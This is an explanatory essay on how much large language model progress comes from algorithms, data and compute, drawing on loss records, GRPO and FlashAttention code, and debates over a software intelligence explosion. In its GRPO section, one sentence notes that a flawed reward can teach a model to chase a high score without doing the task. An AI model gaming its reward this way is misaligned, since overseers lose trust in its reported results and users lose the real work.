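More elaborate code doesn't necessarily help. The Apple team replaced fastText with a 302-million-parameter language model, which classified 82% of pages correctly instead of 75%. A model trained on the pages it selected scored 61.6 on the ten benchmarks, compared with 62.2 for one trained on fastText's selection.

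The code doesn't contain the choice of examples. For the "good" pages, DataComp-LM chose simple explanations from a Reddit forum and a collection of instructions with answers, after training models on one candidate after another and comparing benchmark scores. The filter also comes at the end of a long pipeline that downloads pages, extracts their text and removes duplicates.

The classifier is therefore short enough to count as a short code change. Most of the corpora in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from Common Crawl, so much of their data gain came from software that extracts and chooses text. If all of that software counts as code, code accounts for nearly the whole 15-fold gain. If only the recipes count, its share is 8% to 48%, depending on which of the two changes is made first.

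Expert data is different because people have to produce it. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each have yearly revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from the large AI developers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mentions an OpenAI project that reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Filtering web data could not have supplied these demonstrations, because people usually publish the finished financial model without the steps. Forethought also points out that filtering can only raise the average quality of a corpus towards the best that people have already written.

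Synthetic data is harder to classify. A program that asks a model to rewrite web pages can be as short as a filter, but it needs a capable model and a lot of compute. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus includes 1.9 trillion tokens of rephrased text. Generating that many tokens with a 10-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.9 × 10¹² = 3.8 × 10²² FLOPs, more than half of what the Apple team used for each of its longest training runs. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that gains from synthetic data should count as algorithmic, since better algorithms produce the data.

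Measured savings can also leave out the compute used to produce the data. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of Google's BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, a more than 30-fold gain in compute efficiency. But Google had to train BERT first, so training both models took 103% of BERT's training compute.

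## What do laboratory figures show about pretraining and reinforcement learning?

Academic experiments and public speedruns can test only published methods. The largest developers keep many of their methods secret, so their progress may have been faster than public estimates suggest. Since 2025, people at Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed a few figures of their own.

### Compute multipliers

In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described progress in terms of "compute multipliers", in a passage that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes. For example, a multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach 40% on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds many multipliers. Most are about 1.2, some are about 2, and occasionally one is about 10. In 2020, his team had estimated the combined gain at 1.68 times a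 year, and he guessed that it had since risen to perhaps 4 times a year.

The small multipliers are about the size of the gains researchers have measured for published edits, such as SwiGLU (1.17), attention over earlier layers (1.25) and Muon (1.1 to 1.3). To reach a combined multiplier of 4 in a year, a company would need about eight multipliers of 1.2, or four of 1.2 and one of 2. This assumes the gains multiply in full, but Gundlach and colleagues found that they overlap.

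Byrnes doubts the figure. A fourfold gain every year for seven years would compound to about 16,000. Even if progress was slower at first, Byrnes thinks Amodei's account implies a factor of at least 3,000, far above Byrnes's estimate of less than 10 for learning algorithms since 2018. Double counting may explain the gap, and Byrnes thinks it can happen with new hardware as well as with systems software. Suppose a company buys chips that can compute with fewer bits per number, its staff adapt the training code to them, and costs fall by a factor of 1.3. Statistics on the price of a FLOP already include that saving, so someone who also counts it as algorithmic progress gets a total of 1.3 × 1.3, or 1.69.

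Amodei's definition allows for this, because it includes ways of running a model more efficiently on the hardware. It also measures success on a task, so better data counts. In Patel and Han's experiment, better recipes and data together were worth a factor of 1.57 a year on benchmarks. Multiplying that by about 1.3 a year for cheaper hardware gives 2.0. To reach Amodei's 4, systems work, training after pretraining and unpublished methods would have to supply another factor of 2. Amodei knows Anthropic's unpublished methods, and Byrnes admits having no experience of training language models. But Amodei didn't list the multipliers, so nobody outside Anthropic can check how many of them are edits to the model.

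### OpenAI's loss record

The loss record that Pachocki released in November 2026 is more specific. The table shows eight of its 13 models, all tested on OpenAI's own code. The values come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and, for the later models, from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

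| Model | Year | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

These losses are far below the speedrun's target of 3.28 because code is much easier to predict than web text. A loss of 0.761 nats is a perplexity of 2.1.

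The loss barely moved for years and then fell quickly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain of METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR also gives a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on how the lines are fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

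### What could have caused the faster fall?

A steady increase in compute would not produce this shape, because the loss would fall by less each year under a power law. Either compute began to grow faster or something else changed.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that both happened, for ordinary reasons. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. That is close to the point where METR's two lines meet. By gw's estimate, five to six months then passed before GPT-6.2, while outsiders usually put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months. OpenAI would have had time to fix its problems, apply the accumulated ideas and then use computing power that it had not been able to use before. gw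 presents this as the explanation that others have to beat, not as established fact.

If gw is right, the steep part of the curve is mostly delayed progress, and the average rate is a better guide than either line. The loss fell by 0.23 between GPT-3.5 in late 2022 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026, or just under 0.06 a year.

Better data could also have lowered the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cites working out how much code to put in the training mix as an example of the dull work that still brings gains. The share of code matters more than usual here because the test is entirely code. A model trained on a larger share would probably do better on it, even if it became no better at predicting other text.

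AI-assisted research may also explain some of the progress, but only through the new methods or data it helped produce. Agents that write and run experiments could help a company find more small multipliers in a year. The biggest effect of AI-assisted research may be still to come, since OpenAI's post says an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027.

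Part of the shape may also be a measurement artifact. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, and OpenAI admits that its held-out data set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase considers an artifact unlikely but notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not account for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries about 5% more surprisal, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.86 with the old tokenizer. The change could therefore make progress before 2026 look too slow, but it can't explain a fall that began two years later.

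METR's graph uses release dates, which causes a similar problem because a company can hold back one model and release the next quickly. If two models finished training six months apart but came out two months apart, the loss would seem to fall three times as fast as it did.

### Why the loss alone can't settle it

To divide the fall among these causes, we would first need to convert it into compute, and that depends on the floor for OpenAI's code, which nobody outside the company knows. The next table shows how much more effective compute it would take to go from GPT-4.5's loss to GPT-6.2's, using the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured on web text:

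| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, GPT-4.5 | Reducible loss, GPT-6.2 | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.576 | 0.461 | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 0.376 | 0.261 | 51 times |
| 0.6 | 0.276 | 0.161 | 330 times |

Even if the total were known to be 50, OpenAI could have reached the same loss with 50 times the FLOPs and no new methods, 10 times the FLOPs and methods worth a factor of 5, or no extra FLOPs and methods worth a factor of 50. Raschka therefore asks for the same graph with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis. If the graph showed several models trained with different budgets, better methods would move the points to a lower curve, while more compute would only move them along the old one.

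Figures in FLOPs would still not separate the effects of data from those of code. To separate them, OpenAI would have to train a model with an old recipe on its new data, as Patel and Han did with public recipes and datasets.

### Anthropic's loss record

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released it in reply to Pachocki. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study. These are some of the values that 机器之心 reports:

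| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
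| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies used different test data, so we can compare only the shapes of their loss curves. A loss of 0.237 doesn't mean that Claude predicts text better than a GPT model with a loss of 0.761. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview. From then until November 2026 it fell by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast, or about one and a half times as fast if we count only released models. METR also finds a speed-up at Anthropic, though a less clear one than at OpenAI, and suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

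Percentages support this. In 2026 OpenAI's loss fell at a rate of roughly 19% a year and Anthropic's at 13–18%, depending on whether unreleased models count. Before that, the rates were about 2% and 7%. The companies moved at similar speeds in 2026, and OpenAI had more ground to make up. This fits gw's account of a backlog, but a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic sped up too. (Percentages of the total loss are only a rough guide, since the floors of the two data sets may differ.)

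Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, and many took much less. DeepMind used 5.8 × 10²³ FLOPs to train Gopher in 2021. If the compute used in the largest training runs had grown fivefold every year since, it would have reached about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOPs by 2026, at least 18 times what these Claude models used.

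Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOPs in one run. This is the strongest statement from inside a laboratory that methods now matter more than the size of the training run. But the figure is only an upper limit, and without the FLOPs for each model, nobody can turn Anthropic's curve into a compute-equivalent gain. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. The total for a single run doesn't include that compute, and "algorithmic progress" here may include better data as well as better code.

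### Higher scores at the same loss

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes out long solutions to problems, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This is how OpenAI's o1 and o3 could score 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss. At Anthropic, the capability score rose from 130 to 140.5 across three Sonnet models that all had a loss of 0.279.

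Loss and score are only loosely related among the 2026 models too. Anthropic's unreleased August model and Fable 5.2 differ by only 0.001 in loss but by 3.6 points in score. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points.

The scores are less reliable for comparing models from different companies than models from the same company, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI models in their public one. The scores also depend on the version of the index. Epoch AI, which maintains the public version, gives o3 a score of 147, with a range of 145 to 149.

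### GRPO

The rule that updates the model in this kind of training can be very short. A well-known example is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for its reasoning model R1. The model, here called the policy, writes a group of answers to the same problem. A checker gives each answer a reward r, such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

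advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

With the log-probabilities of the tokens already computed, the core takes four lines:

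```
adv = (reward - reward.mean()) / (reward.std(correction=0) + 1e-6)
ratio = torch.exp(logp_new - logp_old)     # answers x tokens
gain = torch.min(ratio * adv[:, None], ratio.clamp(0.8, 1.2) * adv[:, None])
loss = -gain.mean()
```

The ratio measures how much more likely a token has become since the model wrote the answer. Once a token in a good answer is 20% more likely, the clamp stops the update from raising its probability further, which keeps one small group of answers from changing the model too much. DeepSeek's full version also penalizes the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how good each partial answer is. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which makes the program shorter and saves memory.

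These lines work only with a capable base model. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time has a 90% chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight attempts, while a model that solves it once in a thousand attempts has a 0.8% chance. Pretraining therefore determines which problems reinforcement learning can use. The model also learns nothing from a problem it always solves, so the tasks have to become harder as it improves.

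The tasks also need reliable checkers. Comparing a number with the known answer takes one line of code, but checking whether an agent has repaired a large program requires the program, a set of tests and a safe place to run them. Most of the work goes into building such environments rather than into the update rule. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of them, and a flaw in one reward can be enough to teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task.

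The third requirement is compute. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes eight answers of 10,000 tokens each to one problem. Writing them takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token and training on them about 6, which comes to 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. The same compute would pretrain the model on about 107,000 tokens of text, each of which gives it something to predict, whereas the checker in the reinforcement learning example returns only eight verdicts of right or wrong.

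### What was reasoning training worth?

Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, a model would need a loss of about 0.842 to match o3's 22-point gain through pretraining alone. With the same three floors and exponent as before, lowering the loss from 0.904 to 0.842 takes between 3 and 11 times the compute. A rate based on two models is weak evidence, especially since GPT-4.5 also had some training after pretraining, but the result is of the same order of magnitude as Epoch AI's estimate.

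A factor of 10 would be far larger than the measured gain from any edit to the transformer block or the optimizer. On a logarithmic scale, it is more than twice the factor of 2.6 that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to all the later changes to pretraining, though the 2.6 is based on loss and the 10 on benchmark results.

The improvement can't all be attributed to the update rule. Epoch AI points out that several changes arrived within the same few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies used more compute on each answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens where its predecessor wrote 500 uses about 20 times as much compute per answer, which a comparison of training compute doesn't include.

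The gain also depends on the task. On three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Progress on the fourth, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions.

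### Why scores didn't speed up with the loss

If lower loss makes models more capable, OpenAI's scores should have risen faster in 2026 along with the fall in loss. METR found no such acceleration in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own index. In a research note of 5 December 2026, summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers proposed that this is because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. In their explanation, the balance between lower loss and better use of tokens has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

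On this reading, reasoning training raised OpenAI's scores while the loss was flat. Epoch AI's public index rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, before the loss began to fall quickly. In 2026, some of the gains would have come from better pretraining instead, and scores kept rising at a similar rate overall. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

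In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread with comments from December 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that the rate of improvement in scores roughly doubled once at each company, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's change to coding agents that help with research. But nobody offered that explanation for OpenAI's change in 2024, when agents were much weaker, and nostalgebraist asks why both shouldn't have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted later. If so, much of Anthropic's recent acceleration is a one-time gain from a known method, and is weak evidence of how quickly AI agents are finding new ones.

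## Do the gains come from compact insights or from scale?

The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic don't show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute, and researchers disagree about which mattered more even where the data are public. Some think that a few compact ideas produced most of the gains and that the field then quickly approached a limit. Others see a long accumulation of improvements, each of which took substantial resources to find. A third group credits scale and values ideas mainly for making more compute usable.

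### A few ideas, then a ceiling

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that people who work on a machine learning task soon come close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. Byrnes associates this view with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who suggested in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and non-AI software of 2017, could nearly reach the state of the art in three years. Unlike Christiano, Byrnes makes an exception for rare shifts to a new approach.

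The history since 2017 fits this fairly well. The transformer was a shift of that kind, and compute-optimal data scaling corrected one large mistake. Byrnes credits all other changes to the learning algorithm with less than a factor of 10. The mistake lasted until 2022, which seems like a long time for a field near its ceiling. Byrnes suggests that it made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it took many expensive runs.

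Systems software has a more definite limit, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's peak speed. A commenter on the essay collected published figures for large training runs. Megatron-LM used 30% of the peak on a single chip in 2019, Google's PaLM used 46% on 6,000 chips in 2022, and Meta's Llama 4 used 39% on 32,000 chips in 2025. A developer at 39% can gain at most a factor of 2.6 from better use of the same chips. Keeping the percentages steady still took a lot of work, since keeping 32,000 chips busy is much harder than keeping one busy.

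The limit on gains from learning algorithms is less certain. Byrnes first estimated the gain at a factor of 3 to 5, then raised it to 10 after commenters named changes he had missed. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun also kept finding small gains after dozens of records.

### Many improvements, each costly to find

Byrnes describes the rival view as a belief that there are a great many possible improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and are together worth orders of magnitude. Its supporters can point out that existing estimates leave out many methods. The commenter who collected the figures for chip use also listed untested methods from DeepSeek and Kimi models, including multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, and new rules for balancing experts. The commenter counted more than 40 innovations in the field, while Gundlach and colleagues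 had tested about six. A coauthor of that study replied that it deliberately covered only work up to 2023.

Whether 40 changes matter depends on their average size. If each were worth a factor of 1.2 and the gains multiplied in full, the total would be about 1,500. At 1.05 each, it would be 7. The total would stay below Byrnes's limit of 10 only if the changes averaged less than 1.06.

Single edits often measure higher than that, including RMSNorm (1.09) and SwiGLU (1.17). But gains overlap when developers combine changes, and some items on the commenter's list save memory or are applied after pretraining, so they wouldn't lower the loss at equal FLOPs. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to remove all the changes together from a large modern model and retune what was left, rather than test the changes one at a time.

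### General methods that use more compute

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are eventually the most effective, "by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if their compute were fixed, which leaves human knowledge of the problem as one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a slightly longer period than a typical project, far more compute becomes available, and a general method that can use it performs better. In Sutton's chess example, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, while most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game.

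The transformer fits this pattern. Its code contains no rules of grammar, and its compute advantage over the LSTM grows with the training budget. Pre-norm fits too, because it lets developers train deeper networks. The evidence on data filters also fits, because filters encode somebody's judgement of what good text is, and in experiments by Mohri and colleagues, large models with enough training did best without them.

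Sutton's argument leaves room for ideas to matter. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises it as scaling up compute with simple algorithms that can use it effectively, and deep search and attention were both ideas. Sutton and Byrnes could therefore both cite the transformer as evidence. How much credit the idea deserves depends on how replaceable it was. If many designs could have used a 10,000-fold increase in compute effectively, scale deserves most of the credit. The modernized LSTM reached a lower loss than transformers at equal compute, which suggests that at least one other design can do well, but its designers could draw on years of work on transformers.

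### Are insight and scale complements?

Two things are complements if each is worth more when there is more of the other. Whether this is true of ideas and compute depends on the unit. The fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues give these values for reducible loss, in nats:

| Training compute | LSTM | 2017-style transformer | Difference | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs (typical in 2017) | 2.31 | 1.71 | 0.60 | 86 |
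| 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs (typical in 2023) | 1.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1,400 |

The gain from the transformer is 16 times as large at the larger budget when measured in compute, but slightly smaller when measured in nats. The second row is an extrapolation from much smaller models. The two results are consistent because each further drop in loss takes more compute than the one before. People who say that insight and scale are complements are usually referring to compute-equivalent gain.

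*Rethinking LLM Advancement* sorts changes into compute-independent ones, which help at every size, and compute-dependent ones, which pay off mainly at large budgets. Sanderson and colleagues estimated each gain from published results, then tested five of the changes on models with about 50 and 110 million parameters:

| Change | Class | Published results | 50 million | 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
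| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| One set of keys and values for all heads | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
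| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | – | – |

The compute-dependent changes helped more in the larger model, as expected from their classification. But the combined gain from the compute-independent changes fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size, so their benefit also depended on scale. Sanderson and colleagues stopped every run after 50,000 updates, although a full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge. Longer runs might have given a different trend.

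The paper's results for the larger model also contradict each other. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, better than the baseline's 3.542, but its reported gain is 0.96. By the paper's definition, a version that beats the baseline's loss in the same number of updates must have a gain above 1. The version with shared keys and values, which reached 3.535, has the same problem. If the losses are right, sparse attention already helped at 110 million parameters, which would strengthen the case that its benefit depends on scale.

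Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, wrote in a guest post for Epoch AI that compute-dependent changes account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, and he called hardware and algorithms complements. The estimates from published results multiply to a gain of 670 to 3,850 times for compute-dependent changes and 2.8 times for compute-independent ones. The 99% seems to come from comparing these factors directly. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the compute-dependent share is 86–89%. Most of that share comes from the transformer and mixture of experts.

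### FlashAttention changes speed, not FLOPs

Some ideas never show up in a comparison at equal FLOPs. Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention in 2022 to fix a problem with memory. The obvious way to compute attention is to store every score, which means 16.8 million scores per head for 4,096 tokens. The chip writes the scores to its large but slow main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes out the weights, and reads those back to average the values. A modern chip calculates much faster than it moves data, so moving the data takes most of the time.

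FlashAttention processes the keys and values in blocks that fit in a small, fast memory, and keeps only running totals. For one query q, a simplified version is:

```
top, bottom = 0, 0
for K, V in blocks:
    w = exp(q @ K.T / sqrt(d))
    top = top + w @ V
    bottom = bottom + w.sum()
output = top / bottom
```

Suppose four tokens have scores of 1, 2, 0 and 3 and values of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The first block of two gives a top of 175.0 and a bottom of 10.1. The second adds 833.4 and 21.1. The output is 1,008.4 / 31.2 = 32.3, exactly what a softmax over all four scores would give. (The real program also tracks the largest score so far, to keep the exponentials from overflowing.)

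Sanderson and colleagues report that FlashAttention is 2 to 4 times as fast as PyTorch's default attention and allows sequences about four times as long. In their own tests, it cut training time from 106 minutes to 83 for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 for the larger one, making training 1.3 and 1.5 times as fast. The whole run speeds up less than attention does because the other layers take as long as before. For example, if attention takes half the training time and becomes three times as fast, the run becomes 1.5 times as fast.

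A code change that only makes chips run faster has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1, since the model still needs the same number of FLOPs to reach a given loss. But if the change makes training 1.5 times as fast, a company with a fixed number of chips and a deadline can do 1.5 times as many FLOPs. A study that divides progress between algorithms and compute would count those extra FLOPs as compute, so part of the progress such studies credit to scale comes from clever programming.

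### Is a short edit a cheap one?

Barnett added up the FLOPs behind each innovation's original experiments. The last column below converts some of these totals into money, assuming $3 an hour for an H100 chip, as in Karpathy's nanochat run, and 40% of its peak speed:

| Innovation | Central edit | FLOPs in experiments | Cost at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | One line | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | $40 |
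| Transformer | A new architecture | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $80 |
| Rotary embeddings | About 20 lines | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | $200 |
| SwiGLU | One line | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | $1,200 |
| Larger constant in rotary embeddings | One number | 1.0 × 10²² | $21,000 |
| Compute-optimal data scaling | Two numbers | 1.05 × 10²³ | $220,000 |

Changing one number in rotary embeddings took about 250 times as much compute as the transformer, because Meta's researchers had to show that the change worked on long texts in large models. The total for compute-optimal data scaling can't include training Chinchilla itself, which took another 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. Including that run, the two numbers cost about $1.5 million.

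Even this is little compared with a $100 million training run, but these totals leave out failed experiments. In the 2021 retest of transformer modifications, about one variant in five clearly helped. If each failure costs as much as a success, each success costs five times as much at that rate, not counting the many ideas researchers abandon before they publish anything. A developer who copies a published edit pays none of these discovery costs.

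Discovery has also become more expensive. Leaving out the nine innovations that needed hardly any FLOPs, Barnett found that the compute used to develop a new one grew by a factor of 2.53 a year. Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so spending on experiments nearly doubled annually. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware. Testing one method for splitting a model among chips, for example, took the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

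These results give some support to the idea of many compute-intensive improvements, but they don't show that discovery needs the largest computers. Training runs at the frontier grew even faster, by 4 to 5 times a year, so the typical experiment shrank as a share of the largest run. Barnett also estimates that researchers could have found about half of the 36 innovations with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with eight H100s. However, this estimate counts every innovation equally, including RMSNorm and compute-optimal data scaling. It also leaves out later work to confirm that an idea still helps in large models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale.

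More compute can also reduce the skill needed to spot a good idea. Forethought points out that if the transformer were first invented today, even a badly written version would easily beat an LSTM at today's compute budgets. It might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but the difference would still be obvious. In 2017 the advantage was smaller, and a few bad settings could have hidden more of it.

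### Could software improve quickly with compute held fixed?

If AI systems take over AI research, better AI could speed up the research that produces the next improvement. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating without more chips. Many models of it depend on one ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Each round of improvement comes faster than the last if r is above 1, and progress slows if r is below 1. The efficiency estimates come from years when training compute was growing fast. If some of the measured gain depended on that growth, the estimate of r is too high for a world with fixed compute.

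*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose mixture of experts is worth a factor of 1.1 when researchers discover it. Training budgets then grow 1,000-fold, and at that scale the same technique is worth a factor of 4. A company that measures the gain at the end would record a factor of 4, but it would have gained only a factor of 1.1 if its compute had stayed fixed.

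Davidson thinks companies measure progress over much shorter periods. In the main example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOPs and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. To remove the effect of the larger budget, it should also test the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget:

| Test of the 2026 methods | FLOPs used | FLOPs the 2025 methods would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the 2026 budget | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3.3 |
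| At the 2025 budget | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |

If research inputs doubled that year, r is the number of times efficiency doubled. The correction lowers the efficiency gain from a factor of 3.3 (1.74 doublings) to a factor of 2.5 (1.32 doublings), so r falls by about a quarter but stays above 1. Davidson concludes that the bias is real but small, and asks companies to publish the data needed to check.

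Measured changes support this for short periods. When compute triples, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 1.4, the gain from compute-optimal data scaling by about 1.3, and the gain from mixture of experts, by Ant Group's formula, by about 1.1. Davidson's invented numbers give a similar factor, 1.33. Each change also inflates the estimate only in the year it arrives, because both sides of the next year's comparison include it. When an estimate keeps the LSTM as its reference for six years, the same effect grows to a factor of 16.

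But the correction adjusts only the size of each gain, not the number of ideas researchers find. Researchers may be able to discover some methods only at compute budgets that nobody has reached, and nobody would reach those budgets if compute stayed fixed. Two weeks earlier, in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) had given this as a reason progress might be much slower.

### The case for a compute bottleneck

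Anson Ho, who led the study behind the eight-month halving time, is more pessimistic about progress from software alone in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written for Epoch AI. Models of an explosion treat measured software progress as the product of research. If much of it came from scaling up a few old ideas, they overestimate what more research would achieve. On the other hand, Ho notes that software progress now looks closer to a factor of 10 a year than the 3 that earlier models assumed, which by the formula above would roughly double r. Overall, Ho now considers an explosion less likely, but still gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

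The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research inputs, is low for pretraining. Apart from the transformer and compute-optimal data scaling, the changes they studied raised efficiency by a factor of 2.6 in six years, or 17% a year. Even if research inputs had doubled only every two years, r would be 0.46. This estimate leaves out better data, reinforcement learning and everything since 2023. Ho thinks better training environments might drive an explosion without larger training runs. But reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, because a model must solve some problems before it can learn from its successes.

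Researchers also disagree about how much can be learned from small experiments. According to Josephson, Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from them, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few experiments come near the size of the largest runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. If most of a company's researchers were AI systems, it would have to divide a fixed number of chips among far more researchers. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises this problem.

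Recent evidence from Anthropic counts against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's work on AI research and observed no bottleneck. Davidson notes that research labour had sped up while the growth of compute had not, so compute can't have been a hard limit. But compute was still growing, so Anthropic's experience is weak evidence about what would happen if it stopped growing.

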